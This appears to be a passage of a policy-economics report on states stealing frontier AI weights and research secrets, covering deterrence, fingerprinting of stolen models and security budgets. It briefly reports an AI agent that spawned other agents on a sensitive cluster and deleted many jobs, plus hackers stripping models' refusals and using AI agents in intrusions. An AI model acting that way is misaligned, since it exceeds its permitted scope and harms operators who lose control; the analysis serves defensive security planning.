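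| | Cryptocurrency | Research secrets | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the victim lose the asset? | Yes, except for coins that others freeze and return | No, only its exclusive use | No, only its exclusive use |
| How easily does it become money or power? | Easily, once laundered | Slowly, through better models | Quickly in the state's own work, but hard to sell |
| How fast does its value fall? | With the market price, though freezing can end it within hours | When rivals learn or outgrow the method, possibly after years | Over the months until the best alternative catches up |
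| What does the thief need? | Brokers who will exchange the coins | Researchers, chips and a training programme | Chips and engineers to run the model |

Victims of cryptocurrency theft see at once that their money is missing, so the thief has to act quickly. A thief who copies a file can usually wait, although a stolen AI model provides less of a head start the longer the thief waits to use it.

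Stolen cryptocurrency also has the advantage that a government can spend the proceeds on anything. A stolen model can help with weapons research, but it can't pay for steel or fuel. A 2025 US intelligence assessment, quoted by Senators Warren and Reed in a letter to the Treasury and the Department of Justice, concluded that North Korea was funding its military development by stealing cryptocurrency.

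When North Korea's hackers attack an AI company, they give up money they could have stolen elsewhere. If a team has a one-in-twenty chance of stealing $1 billion, after laundering, from a cryptocurrency exchange, the attempt is worth $50 million on average. If the team has the same chance against an AI company, it should switch targets only if the stolen model is worth over $1 billion more than the best alternative to it. North Korea has few chips, so it probably couldn't get that much value from the model. China's government has less need for stolen cryptocurrency and far more use for better training methods, so its hackers give up much less by attacking an AI company.

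### Whether AI makes theft cheaper

Researchers see some signs that North Korea's hackers use AI, but have little proof of how much it helps them. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which researchers suggested that AI may be helping the hackers choose companies worth attacking. Garcia reported in 2025 that North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs abroad, had used AI to hide their locations.

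After the Binance theft, Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions in a short time and concluded that the laundering was highly automated. This is weaker evidence of AI use, because an ordinary program can move coins between addresses.

The totals don't show whether theft has become cheaper either. Excluding Bybit, North Korea took about half a billion dollars in 2025, and excluding Binance, it took about a billion in 2026. Cheaper theft would be expected to produce such an increase, but the two figures come from different firms, and luck could explain the difference because two attacks in April accounted for most of the losses in the first half of 2026.

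The tests of Claude Mythos Preview are better evidence that attacks are getting cheaper, since breaking into one simulated network cost a few thousand dollars. Cheaper attacks should mainly endanger smaller targets. A 1 per cent chance of stealing $20 million is worth $200,000 on average, so an attack is worth trying if it costs $100,000 but not if it costs $500,000. The same chance of stealing $6 billion is worth $60 million, so hackers would have tried at either price. The weights of a frontier model are closer to the $6 billion case. AI might still make their theft more likely by raising the chance of success, although defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems first.

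AI may help thieves get more out of the documents they steal. Few of the Stasi's stolen documents were very valuable, and its staff never graded most of them. A model could read all 14,000 of Ding's pages for about $20, assuming 500 words a page and $2 per million tokens, and pick out the parts that a particular laboratory needs. It could also explain those parts to engineers who lack the background to understand them, and write code to try them out. That would make research secrets more useful to states that are some way behind, which have gained the least from stolen information in the past. The model wouldn't supply the chips for the experiments or the practical skill that the documents don't record.

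## What theft costs the thief and the victim

Cheaper hacking would reduce a state's expenses in stealing a model, but not the punishment it risks if the victim works out who did it. The payoff formula excludes losses the thief doesn't bear, such as the developer's lost sales or the damage criminals could do with a leaked copy.

### The cost of the operation

Nobody has published the budget of an attempt to steal a frontier model, so any figure is a guess. If 40 people worked on it for 18 months at $100,000 a year each, and used up two undisclosed software flaws worth $2 million apiece, the attempt would cost $10 million. That is small if the gain could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

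Hackers can also spread the cost of their tools over many targets. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, which looked for weak points in networks, and QTRouter, which relayed the hackers' traffic. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the contractors who built the tools worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. Their targets included NASA and the US Senate. Sharing tools makes each operation cheaper, but it also makes getting caught more damaging, since one careless intrusion can lead investigators to tools that other operations depend on. An intelligence service might not want to risk its best tools for a model that will be ahead for only a few months.

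AI can replace some of an attacker's staff. In July 2026 attackers ran up to eight AI agents against Taiwanese government systems for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Lee argues that AI also makes attackers harder to identify, because the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products. Dream, the Israeli firm that described the attack on Taiwan, couldn't determine which model the attackers had used.

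### From detection to punishment

A thief suffers punishment only if several things happen in turn, so the expected punishment is roughly

*F* = chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance that the government responds × harm from the response

If the three chances are 50, 50 and 40 per cent, the thief has a one-in-ten chance of being punished. A response that would cost the thief $500 million then adds only $50 million to the expected cost of the theft.

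Governments sometimes choose not to respond even when they have grounds to. By June 2026, an American interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

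An indictment does little harm to a hacker who stays in their home country. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* describes this as the first such case against a state actor. Criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under any law, according to Just Security. American courts could try Linwei Ding because he was in the United States. Even then, the judge threw out the economic espionage counts, and the Justice Department is appealing, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

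Governments can sanction people they can't bring to court. The US Treasury froze the American property of Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that had employed several hackers backed by the Chinese government. A company with no property or customers in the United States loses little from such a freeze. But the law behind the October sanctions over Google's files also covers anyone who knowingly benefits from a significant theft. An AI company that accepted stolen weights from its own government could therefore face sanctions, which gives the government another reason to keep the model inside its ministries.

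Export controls threaten an AI company more directly because it needs chips, but they have not always worked. Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025 but still released GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking. Just Security notes that some Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

Stealing models in return works poorly against a state that is behind in AI. The United States would gain nothing by stealing Kimi K3, which anyone can download, and a state without AI companies has no models to lose. The thief's government can also retaliate against whoever punishes the theft. In July 2026, soon after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, China imposed export and procurement restrictions on some American companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control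 and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Just Security expects limits on critical minerals to do more damage, since the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

### How a developer might recognise its own model

If a thief sells access to a stolen model, the developer can test it by asking it questions. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, describe a method that starts with an ordinary multiple-choice question. Suppose the developer's model answers B and considers D very unlikely. The developer uses its own copy of the weights to find some extra text that makes the model switch to D. It prepares many such questions, sends them to the suspect service and counts the switches:

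score = answers that match the prepared target ÷ questions asked

A copy should make many of the same strange switches, even after retraining or compression, while an unrelated model should make few. If a suspect model scores 40 out of 50 and unrelated models score about 8, the developer can be fairly confident that it is a copy. In tests on four model families, the average AUC was 0.986, meaning a randomly chosen copy would outscore a randomly chosen unrelated model about 98.6 per cent of the time.

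The developer doesn't have to prepare the model in advance, so the method can work on a copy that has already leaked. Another approach is to plant a signature before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trained a model to organise its conclusions on certain subjects in secret patterns, and verified ownership in all 57 cases it tested, with no false alarms.

Both methods work only if the developer can query the suspect model. Wu and colleagues also assume that the service answers test queries like any others, but a wary thief might block any that look odd. A positive result doesn't identify the thief, because the company offering the model might have bought the file from someone else.

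None of this helps if a state uses the model only inside its own ministries. The developer would then discover the theft only if it found traces of the intrusion or its government had a source inside the foreign state. The full extent of the Stasi's thefts became known only after East Germany collapsed.

### Did the 2015 agreement deter theft?

The best-known attempt to deter economic espionage is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage, as quoted by Conventus Law (2015). Earlier that month, Obama had called such theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" and threatened countermeasures. That November, the G20 countries affirmed the same rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

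The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China and counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The agreement can't explain most of the decline, which began in mid-2014 and had already brought the monthly count below ten by the autumn of 2015, as Lawfare notes.

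American threats fit the timing better. The United States indicted the army officers in May 2014, shortly before the decline began, and the steepest fall came in the period leading up to the agreement, when Washington was threatening sanctions (Reuters, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016, reporting FireEye's account). But Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hacking under central control. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists those reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hackers in 2013 and the American measures as factors, so the fall may have had several causes.

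The hackers may also have become better at hiding. The Strategist describes a shift towards the Ministry of State Security, which chose its targets more carefully and was better at keeping its involvement deniable. If so, FireEye's count exaggerates the fall. Other hackers may have moved to different targets. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the security company Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. That rise fits the view that American threats worked, since hackers who fear punishment in one country can look for secrets in another. It is harder to explain if military reform had simply reduced hacking everywhere.

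Some theft from American companies continued. Between late 2015 and 2016, FireEye found suspected Chinese groups in the networks of semiconductor, software and aerospace companies. In 2018, NSA official Rob Joyce said he thought China was violating the agreement, although the number of attacks had dropped dramatically (Reuters, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). The American think tank CNAS (2018) found few obvious breaches, partly because the agreement's terms are so ambiguous.

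American pressure probably reduced the number of thefts. That is only weak evidence that pressure would prevent the theft of a frontier model, because a state that cuts back on intrusions will presumably keep the most valuable ones. The agreement's wording also leaves a large gap, because a government that stole a model for its intelligence service, rather than to help its companies, would arguably not violate it.

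### Penalties since the distillation accusations

American officials had threatened penalties for distillation before the September 2026 advisory. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By mid-October, however, the government had not put any company on the list for distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026), and there is no public sign that it has since. A bipartisan bill announced that month would have federal officials write guidance on defending against distillation, but it would not punish anyone (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

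The accused companies have suffered in other ways. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls by renting chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China must now identify the end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

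But this is a poor example of punishment. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) quotes the department as saying it aims to close a loophole, and the rule applies equally to Chinese companies that have never distilled an American model. A penalty deters theft only if a state can avoid it by not stealing, and restricting chips regardless leaves Washington with less to threaten.

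American developers have made distillation harder. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' anonymous sources. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods of using American models' answers.

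Washington might respond more strongly to stolen weights than to distillation, which isn't clearly a crime. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. A hacker who copied a secret file would be much easier to charge.

### Whether a thief gets a second chance

A state might get only one chance to steal from a given developer. Once the developer discovers the theft, it can change its passwords, rebuild its servers and limit who can access the weights. Other developers would probably do the same, leaving the thief with a single model.

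This assumes that the developer notices. The contractors behind QScan worked for eight years, from May 2018 to June 2026, before the Justice Department seized their domains, although someone may have detected individual intrusions much sooner.

An intruder's expected gain depends heavily on whether copying a model raises the risk of discovery. Suppose an intruder has just stolen one model, the developer releases a new one every six months, and the developer has a 3 per cent chance each month of discovering the intruder. The chance of remaining hidden for six months is 0.97⁶, or 83 per cent. After 18 months, the intruder could expect to have stolen about 3.1 models, including the first. If each act of copying also had a 50 per cent chance of revealing the intruder, the expected total would be about 1.7.

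A state that expects only one chance to steal a model also has a reason to wait. It could keep its access to a developer's network and copy nothing until the developer trains a model good enough at hacking or AI research to be worth the risk. But waiting is also risky, because the developer may discover the intruder or improve its security first.

### What the developer and its country lose

American AI companies have little direct access to the Chinese market, as Just Security points out, so private use of stolen weights by Chinese ministries would cost them few sales. Publishing the weights could cost them far more, because they rely on subscriptions and API sales to recover the billions they spend on training. Just Security argues that Chinese companies already undermine that business by distilling American models and publishing the results.

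The victim's country can also lose an advantage over rivals. For military uses, that loss may be nearly as large as the thief's gain. A rival that copies a country's unmatched hacking model can attack the same systems and may find the flaws that country was relying on. For civilian uses, the loss may be close to zero, since one foreign ministry can translate documents faster without slowing down translation anywhere else.

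### Harm to third parties

People with no connection to the developer or the thief may suffer most. A state that removes a stolen model's refusals of harmful requests might pass it to contractors, who also work for other clients, and each copy gives criminals another chance to get the model.

Hackers already look for models with weak safeguards. Lee reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models for some of the work. TeamT5's chief analyst described DeepSeek as "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". A stolen model would add to the danger only where it was better than these free models.

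### Effects on the race between states

A developer with a long lead has time to test a model carefully before using it. Suppose it is six months ahead and wants to spend four of them on safety tests. If it expects a rival to steal its current model and cut its lead to three months, the same tests would leave it a month behind, so it might shorten them. Governments may feel the same pressure. Lee notes that opponents of a voluntary slowdown in AI development already worry about how it would affect competition with China.

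Expecting theft can weaken the leader's reason to hurry. If a rival has an even chance of stealing each new model immediately, an extra month's lead is worth only about half as much. A follower that expects to steal may also spend less on its own research, as East Germany did.

Theft seems more likely to speed up a race between governments than to slow it down, although nobody has measured the effect. The outcome probably depends on what a government wants from its lead. One that hopes to profit from being first has less reason to race if a thief will take the profits. But military planners usually worry more about attack by a more advanced rival, and that fear gives a government more reason to race, because a theft could let the rival catch up overnight.

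Fear of theft can also lead developers to share less. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on its rate of progress because publishing it might help rivals, which leaves governments and the public less able to judge how fast AI developers are advancing.

### A small gain and a large loss

A hypothetical case shows how a theft can be worth little to the thief and still do great damage. A state has a 50% chance of stealing a model that is good at hacking. The operation costs $10 million, and the state faces a 10% chance of punishment that would cost it $50 million. A free model of equal ability will appear in two months, so a successful theft is worth only $50 million. The stolen copy also has a 10% chance of leaking to criminals before the free model appears.

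| If the theft succeeds | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Thief's gain | $50 million |
| Developer's spending on investigation and repairs | $30 million |
| Developer's lost sales ($500 million if the model leaks) | $50 million |
| Damage by criminals ($4 billion if the model leaks) | $400 million |

The state's expected payoff is 0.5 × 50 − 10 − 5, or $10 million, so it goes ahead with the theft. Everyone else can expect to lose 0.5 × 480, or $240 million, which is 24 times the state's payoff.

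A fairly modest threat could prevent this theft. If the chance of punishment stayed at 10 per cent, a penalty of more than $150 million would make the state expect a net loss. Keeping the penalty at $50 million but raising the chance of punishment above 30 per cent would have the same effect. But if the state was hostile enough to count even a tenth of other people's losses as a benefit, the penalty would have to exceed $390 million.

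## How much to spend on security, and who should pay

Because punishment for theft is uncertain, the main obstacle for a thief is usually the developer's own security. A developer could always spend more on security, but the strongest measures slow down research, and it has little commercial reason to prevent harm to third parties.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full control of a computer. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should usually stop.

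| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, basic staff training, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight control of who can reach the weights, software that lets staff use them without copying them |
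| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

Confidential computing means that a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights while the model is running.

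SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort an attacker must make. A leading state can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year but can give top priority to only a handful. Such a state could still steal from a target protected at SL4, but it would have to use one of its top-priority operations.

RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25 per cent at SL3, 6 per cent at SL4 and 0.4 per cent at SL5. Real layers are rarely that independent, because one administrator recruited by the attacker may be able to switch off several.

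In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Either view would make it hard to justify spending much beyond SL3. The case for SL4 and SL5 depends on there being attackers that SL3 wouldn't stop but stronger measures would seriously hinder.

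### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

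Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). An outsider can miss both defences and holes, so it is fair to doubt the exact level. But Anthropic had already conceded that it couldn't stop a capable state, so its objection gives little reason to think that either company could.

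Anthropic made the concession in its August 2026 risk report. It uses a separate scale from RAND's and adopted the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A security blogger's account of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the ASL-3 protections aim to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several undisclosed software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop those attackers. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so "just below SL3" seems about right for a company whose protections exclude the sophisticated ones.

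The August report lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and a fresh login every hour for privileged accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. One incident in the report suggests that an insider could do a lot before anyone noticed. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs.

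Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the frontier companies' security as roughly SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them between SL2 and SL3. These estimates may all rest on much the same evidence, so their agreement adds only a little confidence.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing capacity from several providers, some with weaker security than others. The companies are at least hiring people who know how foreign intelligence services work. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

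### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known method of working out a security budget comes from two accounting researchers, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They assumed that a company wants to keep the following total as low as possible:

total cost = *S*(*z*) × *L* + *z*

where *z* is spending on security, *S*(*z*) is the chance of a breach at that level of spending, and *L* is the loss if a breach happens. Each extra dollar reduces *S*, but by less than the dollar before. The company should stop when the last dollar lowers its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

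In a hypothetical example, the chance that someone steals a developer's model is

*S*(*z*) = 0.2/(*z* + 1)

with *z* in units of $100 million. Without any spending the chance is 20 per cent, and the first $100 million halves it. The theft would cost the developer $10 billion, or 100 units.

| Spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
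| $100 million | 10% | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $347 million | 4.5% | $447 million | $794 million |
| $500 million | 3.3% | $333 million | $833 million |
| $1 billion | 1.8% | $182 million | $1.18 billion |

The total is 20/(*z* + 1) + *z*, which is lowest when (*z* + 1)² = 20, so *z* is about 3.47, or $347 million. The company rationally accepts a 4.5 per cent chance of theft, because reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

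### The 37 per cent bound and when it fails

Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad families of breach functions, the best security budget never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the loss expected with no spending. In the example, that loss is $2 billion, so the ceiling is about $736 million. The best budget in this case is less than half that amount, although people sometimes treat the 37 per cent as a target.

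Later mathematicians showed that the bound holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The proof is short. Let *v* be the chance of a breach without spending and *s* the chance that remains at the best budget, *z*\*. There, the last dollar reduces the chance of a breach by 1/*L*, which is a fraction 1/(*sL*) of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the whole budget must have reduced the risk from *v* to *s* or lower at that steady rate:

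*s* ≤ *v* × *e*^(−*z*\*/(*sL*))

Rearranging gives *z*\* ≤ *sL* × ln(*v*/*s*). The right-hand side is largest when *s* = *v*/*e*, where it equals *vL*/*e*, or about 37 per cent of the original expected loss.

The bound can fail when security works only as a complete package. The same developer might, for example, get no protection until it has spent $1.5 billion, when the risk drops from 20 to 2 per cent. The package cuts the expected loss by 18 per cent of $10 billion, or $1.8 billion, so it is worth buying even though it costs 75 per cent of the original $2 billion expected loss.

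Protecting weights is at least partly like this. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A developer could spend heavily on securing its main servers and still have the model stolen because an engineer had left a copy on a weaker one. The 37 per cent bound is therefore safer to apply to the ordinary improvements of SL1 to SL3 than to a jump to SL5.

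### Why a company spends too little

The developer in the example counts only its own loss. If the total loss were $100 billion, including losses to third parties whom criminals might attack with a leaked copy, the best budget for society would satisfy (*z* + 1)² = 200. Spending that amount, about $1.31 billion, would reduce the chance of theft to 1.4 per cent.

A loss ten times as large justifies a budget only about four times as large, because each additional $100 million achieves less than the last. Raising the budget from the level that is best for the company to the level that is best for society costs another $967 million and lowers the total expected loss by about $3.06 billion. But only a tenth of that saving, $306 million, goes to the company. It would lose $661 million by raising the budget, so a well-run company that acts only in its shareholders' interest won't do it.

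The gap can be much wider when security is expensive. If halving the risk cost $2 billion instead of $100 million, the company would spend nothing, because its first dollar would save it only a dollar and every later one would save less. The best amount for society would still be about $4.3 billion, which would reduce the risk to 6.3 per cent. SL5 may be roughly such a case. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that it could take five years of research and development.

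All of these figures depend on guesses about the loss. A free model that arrives within months would reduce both the private and the social loss. High running costs would too, if Ord is right about how much they reduce the value of stolen weights. Nobody knows the breach function for a frontier developer either, because there is no public record of successful and failed attempts from which to estimate it.

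### An attacker who adapts

The Gordon–Loeb model treats theft as a hazard like fire or flood, whose probability depends only on how much the victim spends on security. But a state chooses whether to attack, whom to attack and how hard to try.

A state's choice of whether to attack can make security more valuable than the model implies. If stolen weights would be worth $1 billion to a state, and the operation and expected punishment together cost $40 million, the state needs more than a 4 per cent chance of success to come out ahead. A developer that reduces the chance from 5 to 3 per cent therefore removes the state's reason to try. But if shared tools brought the cost down to $10 million, the state would try with any chance above 1 per cent.

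If two developers have equally good models, a state will presumably attack the one with weaker security. Each developer can then gain by outspending the other, but the country is no safer unless the weaker one improves too. In this case, a company might spend more on security than is useful to society. This is also a reason to set a common minimum, since a state could steal the model it wants from one careless developer even if the others protect theirs well.

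### The cost to research speed

The other large omission is delay. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models.

A small delay can cost more than the security. If a model takes eight months to develop and new rules slow the work by 5 per cent, it comes out 12 days late. If each month of lead over competitors is worth $1 billion, that delay costs $400 million, more than the $347 million budget in the example.

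A government that wants to preserve its country's lead has a similar problem. Suppose the country's best developer is four months ahead of a foreign rival and has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing that lead to theft. The expected loss is 0.8 months a year. Security measures that slowed research by 10 per cent would set the developer back 1.2 months a year, so they would shorten the expected lead even if they stopped every theft. The government could still justify them by the harm a thief might do with the model, but to justify them by the lead alone, it would have to expect more frequent theft or a smaller delay.

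RAND found that its experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. Some insisted that weights couldn't be safe unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impossible. Software that lets staff use a model without reading the weight file can reduce this conflict between security and productivity.

### Comparing measures by cost and delay

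If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, a measure that reduces the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the developer. If the theft would cost society $100 billion, the same measure is worth $1 billion to society. A measure that delays a model by one week costs about $230 million, under the earlier assumption about the value of a month's lead, so the developer would want it to reduce the risk by at least 2.3 percentage points. For society, a quarter of a point would be enough.

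The table compares some of the main options. The times are rough judgements, apart from the measures that Anthropic already lists.

| Measure | Main cost | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for access | A little staff time | In use at Anthropic | Two insiders, or a software flaw that avoids the check |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slower transfers of models between sites | In use at Anthropic; hardware versions take longer | Compression, or a file split among many machines |
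| Fewer people with access | Slower research and repairs | Weeks or months | Doesn't stop outside hackers who bypass the login system |
| Confidential computing | New hardware and software | Months or years | Flaws in the protected chips |
| Isolated storage for unreleased models | Staff can't easily use the models | Months | Insiders, suppliers and physical break-ins |
| Tamper-resistant module for weights | Designing a new device | Probably years | Unproven for frontier models |

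Limits on outgoing data can provide a lot of security for the money because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out about 3.5 gigabytes a day. If the company capped the server at that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte model through it would take 19 months, and customers would get no answers from it in the meantime. But an intruder who controlled 1,000 such servers could steal the model in 14 hours by sending a piece of the file from each. The company therefore also needs to monitor outgoing data across all its machines, so that someone notices when many of them start sending unusual data at once.

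This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the measure. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and harmful. The first group seems right about servers that only answer text questions. But a tight limit would be a serious nuisance for researchers who have to move whole models between data centres, or for a service that produces video.

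The experts agreed much more about confidential computing. They saw it as the natural next step and thought it feasible in the near term, though it wasn't ready for full-scale use in 2024. *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 specialists, ranks it fourth in importance but doesn't include it among the six most cost-effective projects. Those six include a shared library of security tools, common standards for test attacks on AI companies, and plans for responding to incidents. Such projects are cheap and quick, but they don't physically prevent anyone from copying a file.

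Some caution about the ranking is reasonable because three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells test attacks and security audits to AI developers, and standards for test attacks came second for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The recommendation also makes sense on its merits, since a developer can't know which security gaps to close until someone competent has tried to break in.

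### Guarding unreleased models first

Developers could apply the strictest measures to only a few assets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with unreleased models.

The same security measure can be worth buying for one AI model but not another. For example, a measure might cost $50 million for either of two models and reduce the chance of theft by two percentage points. The first model has been on sale for some time, free alternatives will match it in two months, and its theft would cost $2 billion. The measure would reduce the expected loss by $40 million, so it isn't worth buying. The second model is nine months ahead of any free model, and its theft would cost $9 billion. The measure would reduce that expected loss by $180 million, well above its price.

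Unreleased models can also be cheaper to isolate. A model on sale has to run in many data centres and answer customers over the internet. Under RAND's description of SL5, weights would be completely cut off from outside networks except when a model is in production, so a company can in principle keep an unreleased model in one sealed place.

The saving disappears if the company relies on the unreleased model for its own research. Hundreds of engineers may then use it every day through agents that read files and run programs, much like the agent that deleted jobs at Anthropic. Isolation would slow them down just when the model was most useful. The company might do better to let staff send the model questions from outside the sealed network and get back only text.

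A model can still deserve strict protection after its release. If the developer offers it only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, there may be no equally capable free alternative for months. The security budget should depend on how much harm a theft could do before such alternatives catch up, and the release date is only a rough guide to that.

### Guarding research secrets

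Security money may be better spent on protecting algorithmic secrets if the likely thief has good laboratories but too few chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a method that saves a fifth of the compute is worth about two and a half months of the whole field's progress. Secrets worth a year of progress would let a laboratory do as much as it could with nearly three times as many chips.

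However, protecting secrets literally before weights makes little sense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels for secrets, matching the five for weights. The levels for secrets are additions to a suitable level of protection for the weights, and each developer chooses how much to add. In the paper's example, a developer aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its secrets, because it thinks adversaries are more interested in the weights.

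The first two levels of security for secrets are mostly good habits that a well-run company should have anyway. The third adds formal rules about who may see what, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and separate networks for sensitive work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this level would probably still suit an ordinary company. Levels 4 and 5 could require shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communications.

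Much of the benefit comes from telling fewer people. If 1,000 employees know a method, and each has a one-in-2,000 chance every month of revealing it to the wrong person, it is almost certain to leak within a year. If only 50 know it, the chance is about 26 per cent. This assumes that one slip is enough, which is plausible for an idea that can be explained in a short conversation.

The drawback is that 950 colleagues can't use the method, improve it or point out that it has stopped working. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at the top levels to hurt productivity more when it protects secrets than when it protects weights. The first three levels therefore look worthwhile for nearly any frontier developer. The top two make sense mainly for a few short, dangerous findings that most staff don't need, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

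### Requiring companies to do more

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". According to Faisal, she also contrasted how dangerous companies say their models are with how much they spend on protecting them.

The worked example supports her, since the developer would stop at $347 million when the best amount for society was $1.31 billion. A rule that applied to every domestic developer would also remove the fear of falling behind more careless competitors. Anthropic's policies suggest that this fear matters. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old safety policy set the security measures it would need at each level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, begins with recommendations for the whole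 industry.

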